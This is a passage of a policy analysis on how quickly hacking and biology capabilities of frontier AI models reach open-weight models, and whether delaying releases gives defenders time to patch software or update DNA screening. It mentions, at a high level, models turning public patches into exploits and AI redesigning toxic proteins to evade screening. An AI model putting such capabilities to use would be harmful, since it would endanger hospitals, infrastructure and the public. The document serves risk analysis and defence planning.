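| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
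| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Kimi K3 shows why AISI's warning matters. By Raschka's count, it was 95 days behind in general ability at its release, but The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

The lag measured on the day an open model is released is the shortest wait, because it applies to the hardest things the new model can do. Suppose the frontier rises one step a month, and every six months somebody publishes an open model that matches the frontier of three months earlier. Each release then adds six steps, which have taken from three months (the highest step) to eight months (the lowest) to reach the public. Kimi's 64 days are therefore close to the worst case for defenders, and many capabilities take longer to appear in open models.

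### The further wait for an ordinary computer

The biggest open models need rented or expensive hardware, so a capability reaches home computers later than it reaches open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Open models of any size trailed the frontier by about three months on average in that period, so reaching a consumer card took up to nine months more. If the same lag holds for hacking, which nobody seems to have shown, a model running on such a card could do by April 2027 what Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

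In the meantime, cloud companies could still refuse customers who want to run the large models, but price won't keep many people out. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What software makers can fix in five months

Closed laboratories have used the delay to give defenders a head start. Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a similar restricted programme in November. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that even Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model.

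Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper on the effects of early access to Mythos Preview. The paper compared 13 large American companies that had the model with 267 Chinese technology companies that could not get it. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws, or about 36 extra per company each month. The gain was about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large companies from outside China, which are probably a fairer comparison. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been improving faster anyway. The paper also counted the flaws that companies disclosed rather than those their customers had fixed.

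Fixing a software flaw takes much longer than finding one. People who find a serious flaw customarily give the software's maker up to 90 days to release a fix before disclosing it publicly, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains. Customers then have to install the fix, which often means testing it first and shutting systems down to apply it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8 per cent were still unfixed after a year.

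If a defender finds a flaw on the first day and the maker takes all 90 days to release a fix, half the customers are safe after 145 days, or nearly five months. That is about the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. An extra month of delay is worth more at some points than at others. After four months, customers have had the fix for only 30 days, and Verizon found that most had barely started installing it by then. After six months they have had it for 90 days, and well over half should have installed it. Extending the delay from four months to six would therefore protect a lot of people.

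Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, because an attacker can find it by comparing the old code with the new, which used to require rare expertise. Axios reported that in tests on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, Mythos Preview produced its first demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes, and the slowest of its eight complete exploits took about 5.7 hours. Anthropic found that its public models could also build some exploits when their safeguards were turned off. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

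If restricted models find thousands of flaws and software makers fix them all at once, people with open models can use the fixes to work out how to attack anyone who is slow to update. Digital Today gives two cases, which may not have involved AI, in which attackers used a flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure.

### Hospitals, water and power

In 2017 Microsoft released a free fix for a serious Windows flaw 59 days before the WannaCry attack exploited it. Despite the warning and the time to act, the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The National Audit Office found that the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported systems.

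The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an argument by Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. An organisation can change old access keys or make an offline backup within days, though the Greek body that Vapor Panda broke into apparently hadn't changed its old keys. Replacing a scanner that runs on an unsupported version of Windows can take years, because the hospital has to find the money and keep treating patients in the meantime.

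Too many fixes at once can also overwhelm the people who apply them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were strained. Lambert reads this as the system working, which is reasonable as long as the responders can keep up, but many small organisations have no responders.

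### How long DNA screening takes

In biology, the most direct defence is screening DNA orders, and the screening software can be updated fairly quickly. In an October 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and their partners showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. They worked with the screening companies to develop an update in less than a year, and it caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

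Getting every supplier to screen properly takes much longer than updating the software. In a 2023 test, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. It did not publish a policy requiring federally funded buyers to use suppliers that screen until 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Delaying a model's release by a few months allows time to update the software, but changing the law may take longer than even several such delays.

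Vaccines also take a long time to develop. Work on Covid-19 vaccines was extraordinarily fast, yet Britain did not authorise the first fully tested one until nearly eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

A delay prevents little harm if the model wouldn't have helped anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) provides the best evidence on this for biology. It reports a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or only ordinary internet resources. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material.

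Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but even this could have been chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have slightly reduced novices' chances or more than doubled them.

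This is fairly strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into capable virologists over a summer. The models helped much less than some written tests suggested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but a novice still has to physically carry out the advice.

The trial can't show what current models would do. They are much stronger than those it tested, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, or a group with money and a year to practise.

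Trials like this are also slow compared with the lag between closed and open models. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out six months later. By then, Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, already scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than OpenAI's o3, one of the leading closed models when the trial began. If the trial had found a large effect, it would have been too late to withhold a model of that ability.

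### Is a delay worth what it costs?

A delay of a few months can help a lot against hacking if defenders use the time. The least burdensome way to get that time is for the developer to stage its own release, as Z.ai did, because honest users only have to wait. Z.ai's two weeks were long enough to warn people but far too short for most of them to install fixes. Three months would be much better if small software projects could also use the model during the wait, since they will face the same attackers as Microsoft when it ends.

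Forcing a delay on an unwilling Chinese developer is less worthwhile, because the United States would risk retaliation for a gain that lasts only until the next developer's release. The advantage of restricted models may also be shrinking. Mediafax reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of its hacking objectives and a freely downloadable DeepSeek model met 73 per cent, for a fraction of the cost. The gap was wider in the harder of two scenarios, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. New software will always contain new flaws, so defenders will never reach a point where their work is finished and the restriction can safely end. A delay is most useful right after a big jump in ability, when old software contains many flaws that nobody could find before.

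Nobody has published a comparable measurement of the lag for biology, and AISI's figures for hacking can't substitute for one. The lag may be very short for written knowledge, since gpt-oss nearly matched OpenAI's best model on one test in 2025.

The value of delaying the release of a model that could aid biological attacks depends mostly on how much it would help the attackers. As an invented example, suppose five groups a year try to start an epidemic that would kill ten million people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, postponing its release by six months prevents 10,000 expected deaths. If the model makes success ten times as likely, the same delay prevents 225,000. Benefits that large would justify a restriction with serious drawbacks, but both estimates hold only if the groups don't simply wait for the release. A group that waited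 would attack six months later, and the delay would save lives only if screening or vaccines had improved by then.

Governments rarely need to withhold a whole model to get this benefit. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, might delay an amateur longer than any ban on release would, and it leaves the model just as useful to a programmer or a bank. There is no way to limit help with hacking that takes away so little of the model's usefulness.
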